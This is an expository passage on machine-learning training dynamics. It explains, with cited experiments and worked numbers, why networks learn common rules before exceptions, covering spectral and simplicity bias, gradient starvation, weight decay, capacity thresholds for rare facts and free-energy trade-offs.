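In the toy problem, the parameter d affected only the exceptions. Suppose instead that a linear model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. The 990 ordinary inputs are all (1, 0) with a target of 1, and the 10 exceptions are all (0.8, 0.6) with a target of −1. The output is w₁ on an ordinary example and 0.8 × w₁ + 0.6 × w₂ on an exception, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3 fits every example. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, then in the first full-gradient update the ordinary examples raise the output on exceptions by 0.396,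 and the exceptions lower it by 0.005. Over eight updates, the gap between output and target grows from 1 to about 1.76 on the exceptions and shrinks to about 0.02 on the ordinary examples. The gap on the exceptions doesn't return to 1 until about update 326. After that it halves every 390 updates or so, compared with every 140 in the toy problem.

The same thing happens in a network of any shape. For a small learning rate, one full-gradient update has this effect on the output for example e:

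change in output ≈ −(learning rate / N) × [slope₁ × K(e, 1) + slope₂ × K(e, 2) + … + slope_N × K(e, N)]

Here slope_i is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output on it. K(e, i), which researchers call the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two examples share parameters. It is the dot product of two lists, which show how the outputs on e and i respond to each parameter. If "slay" and "stay" use the parameters in similar ways, K is large for the pair, and learning "stayed" pushes the model toward "slayed". An exception's own term is only one of N, so it can set the direction only when the other terms cancel out or shrink. They shrink once the model fits the ordinary examples.

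*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this competition for a single hidden neuron that responds to examples of two classes. The neuron reaches the output through one weight, which one class pushes up and the other pushes down. Unless the starting values are very finely balanced, the neuron's response to one of the classes falls to zero, and that class then contributes no gradient through the neuron. Because the network has no other neuron, its predicted probability for that class stays at 0.5. The two classes were equally common in this calculation, so a class can go unfitted in this way without being rare.

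The terms spectral bias, simplicity bias and gradient starvation come from research on why training tends to favor a common rule over its exceptions. People often use them interchangeably, but they describe different mechanisms, and more training helps with some more than others.

### Spectral bias

Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Spectral bias is the tendency of gradient training to fit the low-frequency waves first. Frequency here means how rapidly the target output changes with the input, not how common a case is.

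For a precise version, write the network's remaining error after t updates as a₁(t) × φ₁ + a₂(t) × φ₂ + …, where the φs are fixed functions ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. Spectral bias, as *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines it, means that the coefficients of the smoother functions shrink faster. For a very wide network with squared error, the coefficients follow

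a_k(t) = (1 − learning rate × μ_k)^t × a_k(0)

This formula is the same as the one for rare patterns, except that μ_k replaces the pattern's share of the data. The value of μ_k comes from the kernel K and is smaller for functions that vary faster.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) reports the founding experiment. The researchers used full-batch gradient descent to train a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They tracked how much of each wave the network had reproduced and found that it learned the low frequencies first. This held even when they made the fastest wave ten times as tall as the slowest, although fitting the tall waves first would have reduced the loss more.

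Rahaman and colleagues suggest that fast variation needs large weights, which gradient descent can build up only gradually. It also needs weights that fit together precisely. When the researchers randomly changed a trained network's parameters, the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones.

Quasi-Newton methods, which use information about the curvature of the loss, learn in the same order as plain gradient descent, according to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025). In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers. Changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class.

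An exception surrounded by ordinary cases is a high-frequency feature of the target, because the output has to jump away from the rule and back within a short distance. The output can vary less rapidly when neighboring exceptions form a broad block, or when an exception's input is far from the ordinary ones. Spectral bias therefore predicts a delay mainly for exceptions that look like ordinary cases, such as "slay" (past tense "slew") among the regular verbs "stay", "play" and "pray".

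### Simplicity bias

Spectral bias is about the order in which a network fits the parts of one target. Often, though, several patterns in the input would each be enough to predict the label, and the network ends up relying on some combination of them. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simple patterns before the complex ones, or instead of them.

"Simple" was a vague word in this literature until *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, where the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four.

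Shah and colleagues built a dataset with 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. A network that used them all would be hard to fool, since a small change to one feature would leave 49 others still predicting the label correctly. To test which features trained networks used, the researchers shuffled features between examples. Shuffling all 49 slab features had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes, but shuffling the linear one reduced their performance to chance. Raising the number of slab features to 249 made no difference. Yet the same networks easily learned the slab features when the linear one was missing.

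The same happened with images. Each image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The result most relevant to exceptions came from a dataset in which the simple feature was imperfect. For 10% of the points, the linear feature fell in a middle range that carried no information, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. A classifier using the complex features, here 7-slabs, could still reach 100%. The networks reached 94% to 95% on test data and did not use the slabs, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they fitted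 most of the training points that the simple rule could not handle, but in a way that did not carry over to new points of the same kind.

This is an artificial dataset, but something similar happens with real images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images whose class depends on fine texture, such as tissue scans, textiles and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images relied mostly on a few coarse components, such as shading. When the researchers removed those components from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on fogged ones. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs show objects with distinct shapes, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by only 0.6%.

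Why should the simple pattern come first? Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved one case exactly in 2013: a linear network with two layers and small starting weights. In the form given by Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, the network's response θ to a pattern of strength λ grows at the rate

dθ/dt = θ × (λ − θ)

The strength λ is larger for patterns that are common and closely tied to the output. The extra factor of θ appears because backpropagation multiplies each layer's gradient by the weights of the other layer, so a response close to zero grows very slowly however large the error. If θ starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches half its final size at time 6.9, and a pattern of strength 0.1 does so at time 46. At time 10, the strong pattern has reached 96% of its final size and the weak one less than 3%. The network learns the patterns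 one at a time, and the loss hardly changes between one and the next.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved a related result for nonlinear networks with small starting weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter line up along a few directions set by the data. Adding neurons does not add directions, so a very wide network can at first behave like one with only a few neurons.

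### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned an easy feature, it may get most examples right with high confidence. Those examples then have a small loss and produce only a small gradient, even for the parameters that would detect other useful features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score shrinks from −0.5 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.5 to −0.01 at 0.99. So once an easy feature has raised an example's probability to 99%, that example contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning anything else as it did at the start.

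Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculated the consequence for a class in which every example has feature 1 and a share q also has feature 2. Neither feature appears in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of the label. If training stops once the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, then for an input with feature 2 alone

probability ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^q)

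| Share of the class with feature 2 | Upper limit, training to 99% | Upper limit, training to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A network can assign 99.99% probability to the correct label of every training example and still do barely better than chance on an input that has only the rarer feature.

In the accompanying experiment, the researchers brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a standard network on them. It classified altered test images with 100% accuracy and unaltered ones with 43.2%, which is worse than guessing. The training images still showed ears, whiskers and muzzles, but brightness had already brought the loss down.

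*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples. In its simplest demonstration, two classes of points formed interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam all failed to restore the curve.

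A dark dog among the brightened ones would be an exception to the brightness rule. The network would get it wrong, so its loss and gradient would stay large. Starvation affects the thousands of bright dogs. The network could have learned from them what a dog looks like, but once it classifies them by brightness, they add almost nothing to the gradient. The network then has to learn the harder feature almost entirely from the exception, and a large network can instead fit that one picture by some accidental detail.

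The same paper gives an example with real photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. A standard network that classified hair as blond or dark was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men. Starvation is a plausible cause, since features linked to gender are enough to classify most of the images correctly, but we can't tell from this result whether the errors come from starvation or from rarity alone.

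### Exceptions learned, lost and learned again

Many children learning English say "went" correctly at first, later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". This differs from the order the mechanisms above suggest, with the rule first and the exceptions afterwards. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) looked for the children's pattern in a network trained on a problem simple enough to show exactly what the network was doing.

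The inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the rule was one full sine wave, sin(2πx). The exceptions were inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, where the target was 0.8 higher than the rule. They made up about 15% of the training points and were present from the start. Sabatelli trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 256 points for 1,200 epochs, using Adam and squared error, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

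The main measurement was the network's average distance above the rule in the middle of the exception region. A distance of 0 means the network is applying the rule to the exceptions, and 0.8 means it has fitted them. The distance was about 0.65 early in training, dropped to 0.43, and then rose toward 0.8. During the drop, the error on exceptions rose several-fold while the error on ordinary points kept falling.

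The slip was larger when exceptions were rarer. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the training data, or about six points, the offset rose above 0.5 and then fell by about 0.5. At 40% there was almost no slip. Sabatelli also tried three other rules with the same exception region and the same shift. Adding a faster wave to the sine still gave a slip. Adding a bump elsewhere gave a slip of 0.356, from 0.768 to 0.412. The third rule, a cubic curve combined with a faster sine wave, gave a slip of only 0.005.

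Sabatelli leaves open what makes a rule produce a slip. One possible cause is the network's output before training, which is usually near zero for a network of this kind. In the middle of the exception region, the sine rule averages about −0.70, so a network that outputs zero everywhere starts 0.70 above the rule and only 0.10 below the correct answer. As the network learns the trough of the sine wave, its output in the exception region also falls, and training on the exceptions has to raise it again. The cubic rule averages about +0.48 in the same place, with the exceptions farther above, so a network starting at zero is below both. Its output can rise past the rule to the exceptions without changing direction.

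If that is right, some of the early success on exceptions was luck, but perhaps not all of it, since the error on exceptions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 before it rose. An easy test would be to shift the exceptions down by 0.8 instead of up, which should make the slip with the sine rule mostly disappear. Either way, the drop in success is a clear case of a rule overwriting correct outputs on exceptions through shared parameters.

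### When to stop

In Sabatelli's experiment, the same network trained on the same data treats the exceptions differently depending on when training stops. Its outputs for them are roughly right early on, much closer to the rule later, and a good fit after the full 1,200 epochs. As in the toy problem, a developer can't reliably tell from the average loss which stage the network has reached.

The same mechanism also gives early stopping a benefit. Rahaman and colleagues added rapidly varying noise to the targets in a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had fitted the true targets by about the 200th update, when its error on clean data was lowest. It then learned the noise, so the training loss kept falling while the error on clean data rose. Many developers stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise, which would have worked very well here. But a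 rapidly varying exception is hard to distinguish from rapidly varying noise, and stopping at update 200 would leave both unlearned.

More training fits only some of what early stopping leaves unfitted. It worked for Sabatelli because the exceptions kept a large error, and therefore a large gradient, until the network fitted them. A starved feature doesn't keep a large gradient. Once an easier feature separates the classes, the network's score for the correct class grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time, and the gradient left for other features shrinks. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network on images that paired a digit with a photograph, and checked at intervals how well its last layer could identify the photograph when the digit no longer matched. Accuracy was poor throughout, and the bias toward the digit grew stronger near the end of training.

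### Straight and bent boundaries

The optimizer also affects whether a network learns more than the simple rule. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left cluster, but a vertical line does almost as well.

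Gradient descent found the straight line. All its neurons lined up horizontally, so the network's output did not depend on the vertical coordinate. With Adam, the neurons pointed in three directions and the boundary was bent, much closer to the best one. Vasudeva and colleagues prove the difference for sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope and not its size. The vertical slope is weaker than the horizontal one, so the horizontal direction dominates in gradient descent but not in sign descent.

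The bent boundary was only slightly more accurate, by 0.32 percentage points in the main run and up to about 0.6 in some variants. The researchers found larger differences on six benchmarks in which a simple cue usually, but not always, agrees with the label. For five of these, they measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the defined subgroup the model handles worst, usually cases where the cue is misleading.

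| Benchmark | Simple cue | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water in the background | Worst-group accuracy | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 77.2% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | Worst-group accuracy | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Handwritten digit | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
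| Boolean features | One input bit | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam was ahead of SGD on all six datasets, though the size of its lead is uncertain on some of them. Its CelebA result varied by about eight points between runs, and smaller batches reduced its lead there to half a point. On the two language benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, smaller batches increased the lead. Average accuracy did not always improve along with worst-group accuracy. In the runs shown in the table, Adam's average was about three points lower than SGD's on CelebA and one point lower on CivilComments. Adam still failed on MNIST-CIFAR, where it scored 14.2%, so it weakened the preference for the digit but did not remove it.

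These results seem to conflict with the crescents experiment, where switching to Adam did not help. One difference is that a straight line separated the crescents perfectly, so the easy feature could bring the loss close to zero. Vasudeva's clusters overlapped, so a straight line left some errors, which kept the gradient from approaching zero. Vasudeva's proof also uses a loss whose slope stays constant however confident the network is, which rules out gradient starvation. Adam can enlarge a weak slope relative to a strong one, but that may not be enough when the loss is almost zero.

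### When the simple rule is the better one

Vasudeva and colleagues do not claim that Adam is always preferable. They note that simplicity bias can help on ordinary test data (new examples from the same source as the training set). If the simple pattern holds there too, a network that uses only that pattern ignores the chance details of its training examples.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that whether SGD or Muon works better depends on the data. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit, and then tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the added pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon, because the digit's shape was the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

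Another of their experiments shows that a network that learns everything at once can fail to generalize. The network had to translate four symbols between seven input formats and seven output formats through one shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With SGD, the network also got the other 35 right, because the shared layer had learned a single simple representation of the four symbols. With a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest, having in effect memorized each training combination separately.

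In linear networks, that simplified Muon makes all patterns grow at about the same pace, so the weakest are complete first, whereas gradient descent completes the strongest first. Jacobs and Burkholz found that this depends on using large batches. When a batch is small, the noise in a slope can be much larger than the slope itself, which makes the sign of the measured slope almost random. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 1 and each step has size 1. With a true slope of 0.1, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, so the average step is about 0.08. With a slope of 0.01, it is about 0.008. The average steps are then proportional to the slopes, as in gradient descent, and strong patterns are complete first. Vasudeva and colleagues saw something similar with Adam, whose boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

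## When fitting a few points costs more than it saves

The toy problem with two parameters eventually fits its ten exceptions, because fitting them lowers the average loss and has no drawback. In most real training it does have a drawback, because weight decay penalizes large parameters or because a model of limited size can store one fact only by giving up room for another. If fitting a few points would add more to the penalty or to the loss on other examples than it would remove from their own loss, training settles at a solution that leaves them unfitted, and further updates do not help. Early stopping can also leave exceptions unfitted, but only because training ends before their loss has come back down.

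### How weight decay shrinks a rare correction

With plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding ½ × s × w² to the loss for each parameter w, where s is the decay strength. In the toy problem, suppose the penalty applies only to d, the extra output on the exceptions, with a strength of 0.01. Training then minimizes

½ × 0.99 × c² + ½ × 0.01 × (c + d − 1)² + ½ × 0.01 × d²

Both slopes are zero at d ≈ 0.497 and c ≈ 0.005, so the exceptions get about half the correction they need. Raising d to 1 would lower the average loss by about 0.00125 but raise the penalty by about 0.00376, three times as much.

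If the exceptions have frequency π, the same calculation gives

d = π(1 − π) / (π(1 − π) + s)

If half of the examples followed the second pattern, d would be 0.25 / 0.26, or about 96% of the full correction, with the same penalty. The penalty on a parameter doesn't depend on how many examples use it, but the reduction in loss does.

More training makes no difference here, because d settles at 0.497, only halfway to the right answer. At a learning rate of 0.5, decay makes d settle sooner, with the remaining distance halving about every 70 updates instead of about every 140.

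The effect is stronger when a correction has to pass through two layers. If d = u × v, with decay on both u and v, the penalty is ½ × s × (u² + v²). For a given d, this is lowest when u and v are the same size, when it equals s × |d|. Unlike the penalty on a single parameter, this penalty has a slope of s even when d is close to zero, so d stays at zero if the slope of the saving there is smaller than s. The best value of d is 1 − s / (π(1 − π)) if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

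| Frequency of the exceptions | Share of correction, one parameter | Share of correction, two multiplied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 2% | 66% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0% |

With two multiplied parameters, then, the exceptions at 1% get no correction at all, although the network could represent it perfectly well.

These formulas assume plain gradient descent. AdamW could in principle protect a rare pattern, because it rescales the gradients but not the decay. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) tested this on language models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews with AdamW at decay strengths from 0 to 2. It compared the usual average loss with a balanced loss that gives each distinct token the same weight, however often it occurs.

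Raising the decay strength from 0 to 1 increased the average loss only from 0.051 to 0.068, but it increased the balanced loss from 0.066 to 0.163. Much of the increase came from tokens that occurred one to three times in the data, while the loss on the most frequent tokens hardly changed.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the strength of the weight decay. At the standard strength of 0.1, the balanced loss was 0.070, 6% higher than without decay. Even at a strength of 1, accuracy averaged over distinct tokens fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%, so the models still predicted nearly all of the rare tokens, though with less confidence. The losses are also for text that the smaller models had trained on about 26 times, so the result is a better guide to repeated data than to a single pass through web text.

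Pinto and colleagues connect their result with minority collapse, which other researchers described in 2021. In a classifier trained with weight decay on very unbalanced classes, the output weights for the rare classes can become identical, so the network can't distinguish those classes.

Decay hurts rare tokens in some respects, but it can also raise their probability. It pulls the output parameters toward zero, and when they are all zero, every token has the same probability, which is too high for a rare one. This may be why AdamW gave rare tokens about a tenth of the probability their frequency warranted in Kar's small language model, compared with a fifteenth for Adam without decay.

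### Competition for limited capacity

Even without weight decay, a model can run out of capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models learn facts from a small, fact-dense collection mixed into a large amount of web text. Such mixtures are common. For example, Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens in the data for OLMo 2, an open model family.

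The facts came from made-up biographies. Each person had a name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Every time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were reordered and reworded, so the model had to learn the facts rather than a fixed string of words. To test the model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct.

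Researchers trained a model of 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of text and varied the share that came from 320,000 biographies. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

These are averages over three runs. Accuracy rose even more abruptly in a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, from almost nothing at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share. With the share held fixed, accuracy likewise stayed near zero until the model passed a certain size, then quickly climbed above 60%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it doesn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

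Gu and colleagues found that longer training did not make up for a 20% share. They extended the training of the 70-million-parameter model to 512 billion tokens, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. At a 40% share, the same model had reached 40% accuracy after about 400 exposures per biography. If rarity only slowed learning in proportion, halving the share would double the number of updates needed and leave the number of exposures unchanged.

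For shares above 40%, the training time needed grew in proportion. Below that, it rose much faster. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares. The experiments can't show whether the model would never learn the biographies or would learn them only after more training than anyone would pay for.

The model is also large enough to hold the biographies. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained language models on biographies alone and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter across a variety of training set-ups. By that estimate, a 70-million-parameter model can store about 140 million bits. The guessing rates for the four attributes other than birth date imply about 30 bits per person, or 10 million bits for all 320,000 people. Even if the birth date took as many bits as the other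 four attributes together, the biographies would need only about a seventh of the model's capacity. When the biographies made up 80% of the training text, the same model recalled 87% of the facts.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their weight. An item's weight is the capacity it uses, and its value is how much it reduces the average loss.

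Suppose the biographies make up a share r of the training data, and each fact comes up with frequency p within them. If loss is also in bits, storing one bit about a fact lowers the average loss by r × p. Web text offers a different return. Its loss typically falls with capacity M as a power law, C + A × M^(−α), so each extra bit is worth less than the last. Weighted by the share of web text, the next bit spent there lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α + 1). The biographies are therefore worth storing only if

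r × p > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α + 1)

For example, suppose using the next bit of capacity for web text would lower the average loss by two millionths of a bit. Using it to store one bit about a fact that comes up once in a million predictions would lower the loss by only one millionth, so an ideal learner leaves that fact out. It would store a fact that comes up three times in a million. A larger model has already stored the most valuable regularities of web text, so the next one lowers the loss by less. Once that reduction falls below one millionth, an ideal learner stores the rarer fact too.

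The made-up biographies were all equally frequent, so they all became worth storing at the same point. This explains why the model went so quickly from learning almost none of them to learning many. If facts differ in frequency, the more frequent ones become worth storing first, and accuracy on the whole collection can rise gradually even though each fact has its own threshold.

Rearranging the condition shows that the lowest frequency worth storing is roughly proportional to 1 / M^(α + 1). To test this, the researchers trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. With ten times as many parameters, the threshold frequency should therefore be about 19 times lower according to the theory, and was about 14 times lower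 according to the measured trend.

The theory describes a learner that uses its capacity as well as possible, but it does not explain how gradient descent would reach that point. Its predicted exponent roughly matches the measured one, which supports the capacity explanation but does not rule out obstacles in training that happen to scale similarly.

The same jump appeared for a skill the model could not simply memorize. The researchers mixed in problems on finding the slope of the line between two points, with about 99 million possible problems to draw from. A typical run at a 40% share of mathematical text contained fewer than 3.5 million different ones, yet the model solved 60% of new problems. Below a certain share or model size, it learned almost nothing about slopes, so a rare general rule can go unlearned in the same way as a rare fact.

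### Two ways over the threshold

If the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, a developer can pass it without giving the collection a larger share of the training text. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The simpler remedy is to throw some of the facts away. When 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4%. Keeping a random half of the biographies and repeating each twice as often raised accuracy on the whole collection to 37.5%. Keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% brought it back down to 1.2%, because each biography was again too rare. The drawback is that the model cannot learn about anyone whose biography was discarded.

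This experiment also gives fairly direct evidence that the biographies compete with web text for the model's capacity. The share of web text was the same in every case. When the model did not learn from the biographies, its loss on held-out web text was 2.668, almost the same as the 2.667 of a model trained without any biographies. When it learned from half of them, the loss rose to 2.688, and its average score on five general tests fell by 0.4 percentage points.

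The other remedy is to restate facts more briefly, so that each takes fewer tokens and can appear more often. The researchers tested this by continuing to train a 410-million-parameter model on data with a 10% share of real Wikipedia biographies, covering 275,000 people. They added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When these lines totaled 10% of the biographies' length, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. A modest increase in frequency can have such a large effect only when many facts lie just below the threshold. The short lines leave out most of what a biography contains, so the gain applies only to the facts someone chose to restate.

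### From small models to large ones

Many current models are thousands of times larger than the 70-million-parameter model in these experiments. If the predicted and measured exponents held over a thousandfold increase in size, the threshold frequency would fall by a factor of 2,900 to 7,100. A model that large might then easily learn a collection that the small model does not learn at all. The small-model results are good evidence that thresholds exist and fall as models grow, but they do not show which facts a particular large model will miss.

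Gu and colleagues also found a jump in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Those runs used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies and trained for only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens. A 6.9-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to store 10,000 biographies, and with so little training, slow learning could produce a similar jump.

Better evidence about large models comes from models that other developers had trained in full. The researchers asked models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families about 14,000 facts, using monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often each fact occurs in training data. For each model, they found the number of page views above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold generally fell as a power law of model size, with a slope that differed between families.

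The relationship is loose. When the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. Page views are also only a rough measure of frequency, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in more than capacity. Still, one would expect this pattern if larger models have room to store rarer facts.

Small trial runs can therefore mislead developers. Teams often train small models on several candidate data mixtures to choose one for a large model. If the small models are all below the threshold for some collection, adding it will appear to bring no benefit, even if the large model would have gained a lot from it.

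### A price on complexity

Bayesian inference gives a more general account of when extra detail is worth adding. It assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters, rather than picking one, based on how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it predicts the data. Many similar settings can amount to the same solution, and the solution's probability is the sum of theirs. A solution can therefore have a high probability because it fits well or because many settings produce it.

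Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this trade-off precise. It defines a solution's free energy as minus the logarithm of its total probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for every solution. With n examples,

free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here L is the solution's average loss on the examples, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The logarithm is natural, so the units are nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

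The second term comes from volume. With n examples, a setting remains probable only if its average loss is within roughly 1/n of the best nearby. As n grows, the volume of such settings shrinks like (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ × log n. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two simple cases. If the loss is w², it stays below a small tolerance ε for w between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2 × ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is a² × b², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero. This leaves enough low-loss settings that λ is still only ½, even with two parameters. Networks have a lot of this redundancy, so their λ is smaller than half the number of parameters, which is its value in classical statistics.

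Now compare a simple solution that follows only the common rule with a complex one that also fits the exceptions. The complex solution has the lower free energy when

n × (L_simple − L_complex) > (λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n

If the two differ only on k exceptions, and the complex solution saves g nats on each, the left side is k × g. The complex solution therefore wins when

k > (λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n / g

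Suppose there are a million examples, and the complex solution has an extra complexity of 50 but lowers the loss by 2 nats on each exception, about the effect of raising the probability of the right answer from 0.13 to 0.96. The logarithm of a million is 13.82, so the penalty for the extra complexity is 50 × 13.82 = 691 nats, which takes about 345 exceptions to offset. With 200 exceptions, the simple solution is more probable, even though it gets all 200 wrong and the complex solution gets them right.

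More data can change the outcome, because fitting the exceptions reduces the total loss in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for fitting them grows only with log n. If one example in 10,000 is an exception, a million examples contain 100 exceptions, which is too few to outweigh the penalty. The reduction in loss overtakes the penalty at about 3.8 million examples, with about 380 exceptions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) describes how, similarly, a simple computer program that gives wrong answers on some inputs can be more probable than a correct one when data are limited, but become less probable as n grows.

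This holds only if all the exceptions can share the same extra parameters. Ring–rang, sing–sang and drink–drank can share them because they form a pattern. Random typing errors follow no pattern, so each one needs its own correction. An ordinary parameter has a λ of ½, which at a million examples adds 6.9 nats to the free energy. Using one such parameter to fit a lone exception lowers the free energy only if the simple solution gave the right answer a probability below about 0.001. Free energy can therefore distinguish exceptions that share a pattern from errors, but it treats a true exception that occurs only once the same way as a typing error.

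*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ with the amount of information in a model. Suppose someone sends a dataset by first describing a model and then listing corrections to its predictions. Describing the model precisely enough takes about λ × log n nats, and any exceptions the model doesn't handle lengthen the list of corrections. A more complex model is worth using only if it shortens that list by more than it lengthens the description. The paper also estimates λ for language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress without increasing their loss.

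The free-energy formula is an approximation for large n. As Levine states it, the formula requires a smooth loss and a model that can represent the true pattern exactly, and it omits terms that grow more slowly than log n. Murfet and Troiani expect that some of these terms may matter in practice. In the example, an omitted difference of 20 nats would move the threshold by 10 exceptions.

### Whether gradient descent follows the formula

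Watanabe's formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters. SGD starts at one setting and follows noisy estimates of the slope from there, so it can miss a high-probability solution far from its path. It is also unclear what n should be for SGD, since a developer can run any number of updates on a fixed set of examples. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between SGD and Bayesian probabilities as an open problem, and six years later Levine still calls it "a central open question".

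Some experiments look much as the formula predicts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences of number pairs. Each sequence followed a hidden linear rule from a fixed list. A model could learn a general method that works for any linear rule, or memorize the list. Memorizing gives better predictions than the general method for rules on the list and worse ones for all others.

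A longer list makes memorization more complex and reduces its advantage over the general method, which is already close to the best possible when there are many rules. If something like free energy governs training, a model should memorize a short list directly. With a medium list, it should learn the general method first and memorize later. With a long list, it should keep the general method for a very long time.

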